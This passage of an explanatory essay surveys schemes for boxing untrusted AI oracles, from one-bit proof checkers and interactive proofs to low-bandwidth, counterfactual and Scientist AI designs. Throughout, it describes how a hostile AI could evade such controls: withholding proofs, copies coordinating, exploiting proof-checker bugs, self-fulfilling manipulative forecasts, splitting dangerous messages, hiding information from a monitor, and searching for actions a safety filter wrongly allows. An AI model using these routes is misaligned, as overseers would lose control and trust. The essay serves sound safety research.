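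Alice's final design is the Zermelo–Fraenkel provability oracle. Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory is a short list of axioms from which mathematicians can derive almost all of mathematics. People choose a theorem in advance, and the AI submits a proof from these axioms to a checker. The checker outputs 1 or 0, and thermite then destroys the checker. Nobody sees the proof. Bob agrees that this might work.

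In August 2022, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong proposed using interactive proofs instead of written ones. In Christiano's scheme, only a "yes" comes with evidence, but an interactive proof can also provide evidence for a "no". The checker asks the AI a series of questions, some of them random, and an AI defending a false claim is very unlikely to pass.

For example, suppose an answer has two binary digits, x and y, and is valid only if both are 1. The formula x × y equals 1 for a valid answer and 0 for any other. The AI falsely claims that no answer is valid, which would mean the formula's four values add up to 0, but they add up to 1.

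1. The checker asks for a formula that gives the total over both values of y for any x, and accepts only the formula of a straight line. The true formula is x × 0 + x × 1, or simply x. Its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 1, which would expose the lie, so the AI sends 1 − 2x instead. The values of this formula, 1 and −1, add up to 0.
2. The checker picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 57. The true formula gives 57 and the AI's gives −113, so the checker rejects the claim.

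Two different straight lines cross at most once, so a false formula can match the true one for at most one of the 101 numbers. A wider range of numbers makes the AI even less likely to escape detection. With longer answers, the checker can't compute the true total itself, so it repeats the procedure one digit at a time until a single value remains.

Extensions of this method work for every problem in the class PSPACE, the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, however long the calculation takes. These include whether the first player can force a win in many board games, on boards of any size, and whether a theorem has a valid proof shorter than a given length. A copy that withheld such a proof could no longer pass this off as a "no", because the checker would report a third outcome, that the AI had proved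 neither answer.

The AI might still withhold an answer and appear not to know it. It might also be unable to prove a "no". In 2010, a commenter suggested that the AI could prove its proof was the shortest possible. Christiano replied that this would probably be far harder than finding a proof. The contributor who suggested interactive proofs didn't know how much extra work they would require from the AI.

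### Whether withholding can pay

Christiano's scheme works only if the punishment outweighs anything a copy could gain by withholding a proof. Let L be the value the copy places on the reward it would give up, G the value it places on taking over the world, and q the amount by which withholding raises the chance of a takeover. The copy submits its proof only if L is greater than q × G. If it values a takeover a billion times as much as the reward, withholding is the better choice even if q is only slightly more than one in a billion.

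Christiano's solution was to choose a goal that makes G zero. An AI that cares only about which button people press first gains nothing from controlling the world afterwards, and neither does one that cares only about what happens before a certain date.

One commenter objected that an AI in control of the world might find a way to undo its punishment. Others pointed out that the designers would have to make sure the AI kept its goal while it rewrote its own program, which might be the hardest part of building a safe AI. Christiano agreed that the scheme needs this, but thought it would be much easier with a simple goal, such as pressing a button, than with one that captures everything people value.

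The contributor who proposed interactive proofs worried that an AI might withhold answers to influence what people ask next, and called this a potentially fatal obstacle. People could test different AIs on questions of varying difficulty to catch those that withhold answers, but they may not know how hard a question is. They could also decide in advance which question would follow each possible answer, but they would need a complete plan before the AI had told them anything.

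### Whether copies can coordinate

The copies can't talk to each other, but they run the same program, so each can work out what the others would do. They could all choose the same target, such as the first proof in numerical order that contains a harmful message. Each copy would submit a proof only if the target fits its question.

Christiano replied that a copy has no reason to join this plan, and said he could even let the copies communicate freely. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Here, by contrast, a copy that withholds a proof gets its worst possible outcome, and the others can't make up for it. If each copy cares only about its own reward, none benefits from a sacrifice.

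His critics argued that identical copies effectively make one decision together. A copy might then accept a bad outcome for itself because the policy as a whole is better. Wei Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* gives an example with two AIs, one that wants as many paperclips as possible and one that wants staples. Which of them controls the universe depends on whether the millionth digit of pi is even or odd:

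| Digit | AI in control | What the universe can produce |
|---|---|---|
| Even | the staple maker | 10^20 paperclips or 10^10 staples |
| Odd | the paperclip maker | 10^10 paperclips or 10^20 staples |

Before either AI knows the digit, both would want to agree that whoever gets control will hand it over. The paperclip maker could then expect ½ × 10^20 paperclips on average instead of ½ × 10^10. The digit turns out to be odd, and the staple maker asks for control. The paperclip maker now gains nothing by keeping the deal, but an AI that could have programmed its behaviour in advance would have made itself keep it.

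A copy of Christiano's AI might reason in the same way before it knows whether it will find a proof. It could commit to a plan in which some copies accept the punishment and the others benefit. This works only if the copies want something that an escaped AI could provide, and Christiano chose their goal to try to rule that out.

Christiano later gave an example where even that goal might not be enough. A copy that wants its reward might suspect that it is in a simulation whose operator will press the real reward button only if it withholds its proof. If the reward is equally large either way, the copy withholds its proof when it thinks it is more likely than not that it is in such a simulation. A more secure box can't prevent this, because the copy's decision depends on its beliefs about the outside world.

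Christiano added a note to the post saying that the scheme "doesn't work at all", and told a commenter who had brought up Wei Dai's problem the same. His argument for safety had relied on a theorem about how rational agents behave, and nobody could prove such a theorem. The retraction doesn't show that a real AI would sacrifice itself for other copies or for an imagined simulator. Christiano later helped look for solutions to a variant of Wei Dai's problem, as *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* describes.

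The same objection applies to the provability oracle, because an AI can withhold a proof there. But if people ask about only one theorem and never see the proof, coordinating copies of the AI can gain at most one false "no".

### Whether the checker can be fooled

If the checker accepts a false proof, the AI can fake a "yes" and so choose the full bit freely. In the 80-question version, such a flaw could let the last copy send out a trillion digits it chose itself.

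Commenters on Christiano's post disagreed about how reliable a proof checker can be. One said that bug-free checkers already existed, while another estimated that even very good software has about one error per 10,000 lines. A third argued, mistakenly, that Gödel's incompleteness theorem makes a reliable checker impossible. The theorem is about statements that can't be proved or disproved, but a checker only has to read the proof it receives and reject it if a step is wrong.

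Bugs in a proof checker can let a false proof through. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about whole numbers. He wrote it in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The proof was wrong, but Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs, accepted it. So did a week-old version of nanoda, an independently written checker. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), written by Lean's creator, explains that the two programs had unrelated bugs and that the false proof exploited both. Nanoda's developers had already fixed theirs, and Lean's had a fix ready an hour after the bug was reported.

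In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) doubted that a second checker is worth the trouble. He knew of no case where one had caught an error the main checker had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI specialized in cybersecurity had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them.

Lean now also comes with con-leche, a checker with a mathematical proof that it never accepts a false theorem. Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote the checker and the proof under close human supervision. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), de Moura warns that the software that compiles or runs con-leche could still have bugs, so his team added a second version in another programming language, which is unlikely to have the same bugs. Lean's original kernel checked the proof, which also assumes that set theory is free of contradictions.

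Joachim Breitner, who supervised the work, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone asked it to. People would have to assume that a hostile AI would try, and they couldn't let it help write the checker.

The AI might attack the checker's computer instead of submitting a false proof. Lean can run its checks in a sandbox, which limits what a program can do to the rest of the computer. One version of the kernel also stops if something corrupts its memory, so it doesn't return a wrong answer.

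Even a perfect checker can't detect that a formal statement differs from the one people meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. An AI could submit a valid proof that it is false, and people might think the AI had disproved the real theorem.

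### Whether a typical answer is safe

A correct answer can be dangerous even if the AI had no influence over it. Christiano's example was a cure for cancer. If almost all cures that meet the stated conditions would also wipe out humanity, a randomly chosen one probably would too.

The scheme reduces the danger if harmful answers are rare. Suppose one in a million designs that meet the conditions is harmful. A hostile AI with a free choice would pick a harmful one, while a random choice would be harmful only one time in a million. The digit-by-digit method doesn't guarantee those odds, because the shortest design isn't random and might leave out safety features that nobody thought to require. People can add those requirements only for dangers they already know about.

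### What the answers are good for

In Yudkowsky's dialogue, Bob calls the provability oracle useless as soon as he accepts that it might be safe. Alice suggests asking it whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable, and Bob asks how that would save the world. He wants something that would protect people from other dangerous AIs.

Alice replies that the oracle could take mathematics further than people could in two hundred years. Bob says that having the oracle from the start would have saved his own field, research on safe AI, only a week or a month, because its researchers spend most of their time working out which theorems to prove. If they let the AI suggest theorems, it would again have many ways to influence them.

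In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, an earlier post about how to build the box, Christiano suggested asking a hostile AI to design a safe AI and prove that it is safe. Yudkowsky thought it very unlikely that people would know how to verify such a design before they could build a safe AI themselves. Christiano answered that people might not have to find the proof, but would need a formal definition of safety that an AI could prove things about. He acknowledged that writing this definition might be as hard as the original problem.

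The contributor who proposed the interactive version listed other uses, including designing software and hardware, finding security flaws and breaking codes. These would bring money and power but probably wouldn't stop someone else from building a dangerous AI. Designing molecular-scale machines might make it possible to stop them, if anyone could describe the right machine mathematically.

Alice's example question now has an answer. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, as Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several checkers accepted it. They ran the checks on an exported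 copy that couldn't execute any hidden code.

The result shows that checkers can handle a proof of this size. Con-leche took just over three minutes, according to Sutherland, but nanoda took 28 minutes, which would have exceeded Christiano's ten-minute limit. People could also trust the formal statement of the hypothesis, because experts had already examined it.

It also shows how much people can miss when they learn only that a theorem is true. Alpöge tried to produce a version that people could read, but Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that it ran to more than 250,000 pages and that Alpöge called it unreadable. For now, mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true but not why. They can still search the whole proof for new ideas, whereas Alice's oracle would have given them only a "yes".

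MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how Alpöge guided the search and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end. The proof does not test the safety argument, because Claude was neither hostile nor restricted to one bit of output, and nobody had to threaten it with punishment or worry about what its copies would do.

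Bob's objection also still stands, because he doubted that settling the hypothesis would help, not that the oracle could do it. The proof even weakens the case for using a hostile AI, since people have less reason to take the risk if they can get such theorems proved by working openly with an AI. A hostile AI might still be tempting for problems that nobody else can solve, but many of the most important questions, such as whether a new AI is safe to release, can't yet be written as theorems for a checker.

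## An Oracle AI limited to a short list of answers

A proof checker can't determine which shares an investor should buy or which research a foundation should fund. People who put such questions to an AI they don't trust can't verify its answers before acting on them, so they have to protect themselves by limiting which answers the AI can give and what it gains by giving them.

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) finds considerable problems even with an Oracle AI, which can act only by answering questions. Its answers can still change the world through the people who read them. An Oracle that wanted to be free could threaten or bribe its readers, or give advice whose side effects lead to its release. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) mentions informal role-playing experiments in which the person playing the Oracle surprisingly often talked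 a supervisor into letting it out.

### A list without an escape route

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume the worst about the Oracle. It is arbitrarily intelligent, it values escape above everything else, and at least one thing it could say would lead people to release it. Given a free choice of words, it says that. (They do assume that the box is perfect, with no side channels.)

A low-bandwidth Oracle must choose its answer from a list drawn up by people who are confident that none of the answers will lead to an escape. Its reward depends on the answer and on what happens in the world before the episode ends, but not on anything later. The Oracle would still rather escape, but no answer on the list achieves this, so it picks the one that earns the highest reward. In the most extreme version, the list contains only "yes" and "no".

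The reward also defines the question. For a list of companies, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest a reward of this form:

R = (|L| − rank) / (|L| − 1)

Here |L| is the number of companies, and the rank is the chosen company's place when people order the companies by share performance over the week. With five companies, naming the best performer earns (5 − 1)/4 = 1. Naming the second best earns 0.75, and the other three earn 0.5, 0.25 and 0.

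This formula can reward the Oracle for naming a company other than the most likely winner. Suppose one company has a 40% chance of finishing first and a 60% chance of finishing last, while another is certain to finish second. Naming the first company gives an average reward of 0.4 and naming the second gives 0.75, so the Oracle names a company that has no chance of finishing first. If people want the most likely winner, they can set the reward to 1 for first place and 0 for every other place.

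Some answers are hard to score even after people act on them. A foundation that funds only the research project the Oracle recommends has nothing to compare the results with. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest also funding a project picked at random from the list and rewarding the Oracle for how much better its choice turned out. People can judge the difference by their impressions, but this gives the Oracle a reason to pick the project that will impress them most by the end of the episode, which may not be the most valuable one.

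Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual Oracle, can give answers of any length. Each time it answers, there is a small chance that a machine hides the answer from everyone, later compares it with what happened, and rewards the Oracle for accuracy. Otherwise the Oracle gets no reward, and people switch it off before they read the answer. Manipulating readers therefore earns the Oracle no reward, and it does best by predicting what will happen if nobody sees its prediction. The design works only for questions whose answers a machine can score reliably. It also requires that people not ask another Oracle the same question when the machine hides an answer, because the first Oracle might then predict a world in which they read the second one's answer.

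### When safe answers combine

A list of five-bit messages has only 32 entries, so people can read them all before the Oracle starts, but a list of 20-bit messages has about a million. For longer lists, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only shorter ones, but nobody knows how much a superhuman persuader could do with one sentence.

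If people are confident only in messages of up to five bits, they might try to get a ten-bit answer by asking two Oracles for half each. They have judged each Oracle's 32 possible messages safe, but the halves can combine into 1,024 ten-bit messages that nobody has judged. Similarly, a cleaner could find bleach and ammonia each safe to use alone, then mix them and produce a toxic gas.

Each Oracle might supply half of a dangerous message if it expects the other Oracle to supply the rest. They don't need to communicate if each can predict what the other will do, as copies of one AI could. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose running one Oracle, checking its answer, rewarding it and shutting it down before starting the next. That requires a question whose parts people can check separately. If the answer is a ten-character password, for example, they can't use the login page to check the first five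 characters alone.

A single Oracle whose reward depends on more than one of its answers could give a series of answers that are each harmless but together lead to its release, even if it earns lower rewards along the way. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore call it crucial that the Oracle maximize only the reward for its next answer.

### Answers that come true because people hear them

People read the low-bandwidth Oracle's answer before the episode ends, so the answer can affect the Oracle's reward. If investors trust the Oracle, they buy shares in the company it names and push up the price. The table shows the reward for naming each of five companies if naming a company raises its return for the week by 2, 4 or 15 percentage points and leaves the other companies' returns unchanged.

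| Company | Return if the Oracle says nothing | Reward if naming adds 2 points | Reward if naming adds 4 points | Reward if naming adds 15 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 3% | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0% | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| D | −3% | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| E | −6% | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |

If naming a company has a small effect of 2 points, A is the only best answer. At 4 points, the Oracle can make B win by naming it. At 15 points, any company it names wins, so the Oracle earns the full reward for any answer and is choosing the winner rather than predicting it.

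Armstrong and O'Rourke call a reward "top answer preserving" if

argmax E(R(o′) | o = ∅) = argmax E(R(o′)),

where o′ ranges over the list, o is the answer the Oracle gives, and ∅ is a blank answer. The left side is the answer that would score best if the Oracle said nothing. The right side is the answer that scores best when people hear it. In the table, the two sides agree only in the 2-point case. Questions whose outcome doesn't depend on the answer at all, such as whether it will rain tomorrow, are safe in this respect too.

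A yes-or-no answer can fail the test badly. Suppose people ask whether a certain bank will fail this month, and the Oracle earns 1 for being right and 0 for being wrong. The bank has a 5% chance of failing if the Oracle answers "no", but a 99% chance if it answers "yes", because customers would rush to withdraw their money. Answering "yes" therefore earns 0.99 on average, compared with 0.95 for "no", so the Oracle answers "yes" and ruins a bank that would probably have survived. It can do this without having a goal of escaping or harming anyone. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* describes the general problem that rewarding an Oracle for accuracy gives it an incentive to make the world more predictable.

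Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no doesn't solve this. Forecasters usually score probabilities with a proper scoring rule, such as squared error, under which an expert does best on average by reporting the true probability. Suppose customers' reactions would make either a 5% or a 99% forecast correct. The expected squared error is then 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 for the first and 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 for the second, so the Oracle still scores better with the forecast that ruins the bank. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that strictly proper rules fail to deter this kind of manipulation in yes-or-no prediction, and constructs a simple class of rules that does deter it in the paper's model.

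The counterfactual Oracle gains no reward by manipulating the outcome, but its published forecasts can be wrong. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people saw the forecast, a company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would have earned 6, the counterfactual Oracle learns to forecast 6, and the company then earns 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. An Oracle rewarded for the accuracy of published forecasts would forecast 10.5, because 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5. The counterfactual Oracle's error fell to zero only when nobody saw the forecast.

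### What can depend on one bit

Armstrong and O'Rourke conclude that this version is safe because they consider it highly unlikely that a "yes" or "no" would lead to the Oracle's release. They are probably right about persuasion, since one word that the reader expected can't contain an argument or a threat.

But people act on the answers. If a company asks whether to sell a new drug, a hostile Oracle says "yes" when it knows the drug is deadly and "no" when it knows the drug would save lives. However short the answer is, it can cause as much harm as the worse of the two actions.

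A simple calculation compares a hostile choice with a random one.

- Suppose there are m options, and give each a harm of zero or more.
- An option picked at random does the average amount of harm, which is the total divided by m.
- No single option can do more harm than the total, which is m times the average.
- A hostile Oracle can therefore do at most m times as much harm as a random choice would do on average.

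For a yes-or-no question, m is 2, so a hostile answer is at most twice as bad as tossing a coin. This limit is reassuring only if people would have been willing to decide by coin toss, and they would not be when deciding whether to sell an untested drug.

When people base a series of decisions on an Oracle's answers, thirty yes-or-no answers can select among about a billion outcomes, because each possible sequence can lead to a different one. If only one of those outcomes is a disaster, random answers would reach it about one time in a billion, but a hostile Oracle that can foresee the consequences could steer people to it.

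How much this matters depends on whether the decisions interact. If thirty decisions concern unrelated matters, the total harm is the sum of the separate harms, and people can limit it by checking the 60 options one at a time. If the decisions are all parts of one design, such as a new microbe or a power grid's control software, two parts that are acceptable alone may be dangerous together, and checking every combination at one per second would take 34 years.

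### Offering only acceptable options

People can protect themselves by listing only options they would accept anyway. A foundation could have experts reject risky research proposals, then let the Oracle choose among the rest. If the experts are right about every proposal, the worst a hostile Oracle can do is waste the grant on the least useful one.

A short list makes the experts' mistakes harder to exploit, even though every answer on a longer list is equally harmless to read. Suppose the experts miss a danger in one of every 1,000 proposals they approve. A random choice would then be dangerous 0.1% of the time. A hostile Oracle that can recognize the danger picks a dangerous proposal whenever the list contains one, which happens about 3% of the time with 32 proposals but only 0.2% of the time with two.

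This precaution makes the Oracle less useful. It can't suggest anything that people haven't already thought of, and they have to review every option. The most they can gain is the difference between the best option and the one they would have picked themselves. That could still be worth a lot if they had 32 promising cancer treatments and money to test only one. But the precaution rules out asking whether a new AI is safe to release, because people who don't know the answer wouldn't accept a "yes" without other evidence. They also have to be able to accept the blank answer, since doing nothing can be harmful too.

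### Whether a trained AI would care only about its episode

Armstrong and O'Rourke's safety argument depends on the Oracle being indifferent to everything after its episode. When Armstrong announced the design in a post called *Oracle paper*, a commenter asked why it was reasonable to expect this indifference and whether the argument just assumed that the AI would behave well. Armstrong replied that people choose the Oracle's goal, so in theory they can give it one that covers only the current episode, and if the Oracle needs training, they can train it episodically.

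Today's AI developers don't write a goal into a model. They reward it during training, and the model ends up with whatever goals that process happens to produce. *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on AIs that might fake good behaviour during training, calls a concern for what happens after the episode a "beyond-episode goal" and describes two ways a model could acquire one:

- The goal might arise by itself during training. Once the model understands that it is in training, it might decide to earn high rewards so that it, or other AIs, will have more power to pursue the goal later.
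- Training might give the model the goal precisely because models with such goals try hard to earn rewards, and training favours whatever raises the reward.

In both cases, the model gives the same answers in training as one whose goals are limited to the episode, so people can't tell from high rewards which kind they have.

Some evidence suggests that short episodes change what a model learns. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tested a training method that rewards each step separately, so the model gains nothing from setting up a later step. An overseer also rewards steps that look useful for the future. In one test, a language model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to accept it. Nationality affected how well the loan would perform, and a monitor checked that the model didn't mention it. Under ordinary training, the model learned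 to hide the nationality in the rewritten text, where the monitor missed it, and then used it to decide. MONA prevented this without anyone having to detect the hidden message.

This resembles the case of two Oracles that each supply half of a dangerous message, since the hidden text was useful only together with the later decision. MONA also prevented two-part cheating in a programming task and in a simple simulated world with a camera. But Farquhar and colleagues say MONA only removes the incentive that training creates for such plans and doesn't guarantee that a model won't follow one. The language models in these tests were versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is much weaker than current models and far from the superintelligence Armstrong and O'Rourke have in mind.

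The method also differs from the low-bandwidth Oracle in how it assigns reward. MONA's overseer judges a step by how useful it looks, without waiting to see what it leads to. Farquhar and colleagues found that the cheating could return when the overseer's approval depended on actual results. The stock-picking Oracle's reward depends entirely on results, so it has an incentive to influence prices until the end of the week, including through its answer to any other question people ask before then.

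If the Oracle does care about the distant future, the list still limits what it can do with a single answer but no longer prevents it from combining answers. The main limit is then the number of related decisions people let it make.

### A contest for useful questions

In 2019, Armstrong offered $1,000 in prizes for good questions to ask the two kinds of Oracle. He announced the winners in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* almost a year later. Wei Dai and an entrant called William_S shared the $350 prize for the low-bandwidth Oracle. Wei Dai suggested using it to predict crime, and William_S suggested having it criticize plans.

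An Oracle limited to a short list of answers is well suited to criticising plans. People could number the steps of a plan and ask which is most likely to fail. At worst, the answer would lead them to re-examine a sound step and overlook a faulty one, and they would still make the final decision themselves. They would need to avoid treating the unnamed steps as approved. Crime prediction is harder to score, because if the police go to the neighbourhood the Oracle names, they may prevent the crime and make a correct warning look like a mistake.

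Wei Dai also won the $350 prize for the counterfactual Oracle. The best entries in that category asked the Oracle to predict what people would achieve if they did some difficult work, so that they could get the result without doing the work. An answer like that might be a whole research paper, which is too long for a low-bandwidth Oracle to output.

The remaining $300 went to other interesting ideas. An entrant called cousin_it won $150 for finding the "bucket chain" flaw, which affects Oracles whose prediction periods overlap. If one Oracle has not yet received its reward when the next one answers, the second answer can affect that reward. The second Oracle's reward may in turn depend on a third Oracle's answer, so a chain of short episodes can link an early answer to events long after its own episode. Paul Christiano, who had proposed the scheme with the proof checker, won $50 for criticizing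 another entry.

### A harm estimate reduced to allow or block

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different kind of question-answering AI, called Scientist AI, that would have no goals in the world. It would form theories that explain its data and use them to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. It could give probabilities and explanations, but one of its main uses has a one-bit output.

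In that use, the Scientist AI checks actions proposed by another AI. It estimates the probability that an action violates at least one plausible interpretation of a safety rule, and blocks the action if that probability is above a threshold. Whether the other AI can act then depends on an "allow" or "block", much as a message's delivery depends on a spam filter.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that even an AI that only answers questions acts on the world through its users. Several of their precautions resemble those of Armstrong and O'Rourke. The Scientist AI keeps no memory between queries, which makes it harder to pursue a plan over several answers. People can also ask it what would happen if its answer had no influence, as with the counterfactual Oracle. But if that assumption contradicts what the AI knows about the world, the probability it is asked for has no definite value, and a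 hidden goal could influence the answer.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the safety argument mathematically. Training compares the AI's predictions with a fixed body of data and never rewards it for the effects of its answers. If several forecasts would each come true if published, as with the bank, separate code chooses between them by rules people can inspect.

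Before releasing an answer, the system also measures how much releasing it, rather than withholding it, would increase the log-odds of a specified harm. The log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the harm. If releasing an answer raises p from one in a million to two in a million, the log-odds rise by about 0.69, so a system with a threshold of 0.5 would withhold the answer.

Limiting how much each answer can raise the risk of harm doesn't limit the total increase. An answer that raises the odds of harm by 1% adds only 0.01 to the log-odds and easily passes a check on each answer. A thousand such answers would multiply the odds by about 21,000, turning a risk of one in a million into one of about 2%. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate threshold for the whole period of use, and call an AI dangerous if the system would exceed that threshold despite checking every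 answer.

They then prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous AI:

chance ≤ C × R

All the AIs that training could start from are grouped by how far their predictions are from the ideal ones. R is the largest share of dangerous AIs in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

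These numbers are invented, and the value of the bound depends on the real ones. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would take underestimates of risk on many separate queries, all fitting together. If an AI had an independent one in ten chance of making each of thirty necessary mistakes, its chance of making all thirty would be one in 10^30. But a single hidden goal or false belief could cause all thirty, so the real chance might be much higher. Bengio and colleagues also argue that C is small because nothing in training rewards the AI for causing harm, but the proof has to assume a limit on C. LawZero, the nonprofit behind the work, announced it in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which calls it a formal case that rests on assumptions rather than an absolute guarantee, and says that the paper proposes experiments to test those assumptions.

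The argument covers harms that need many coordinated wrong answers, like the thirty choices that lead to one disaster in a billion outcomes, but not a disaster that follows from one wrong "allow". It also assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, which isn't true if the question is whether to shut down an overheating reactor.

Bengio and colleagues' proof also doesn't cover deliberately misleading queries. An AI whose actions the Scientist AI checks could search for harmful actions that get an "allow", just as attackers search for pictures that an image classifier mislabels. The Scientist AI could make such mistakes even with no goals of its own, and the other AI would need to find only one.
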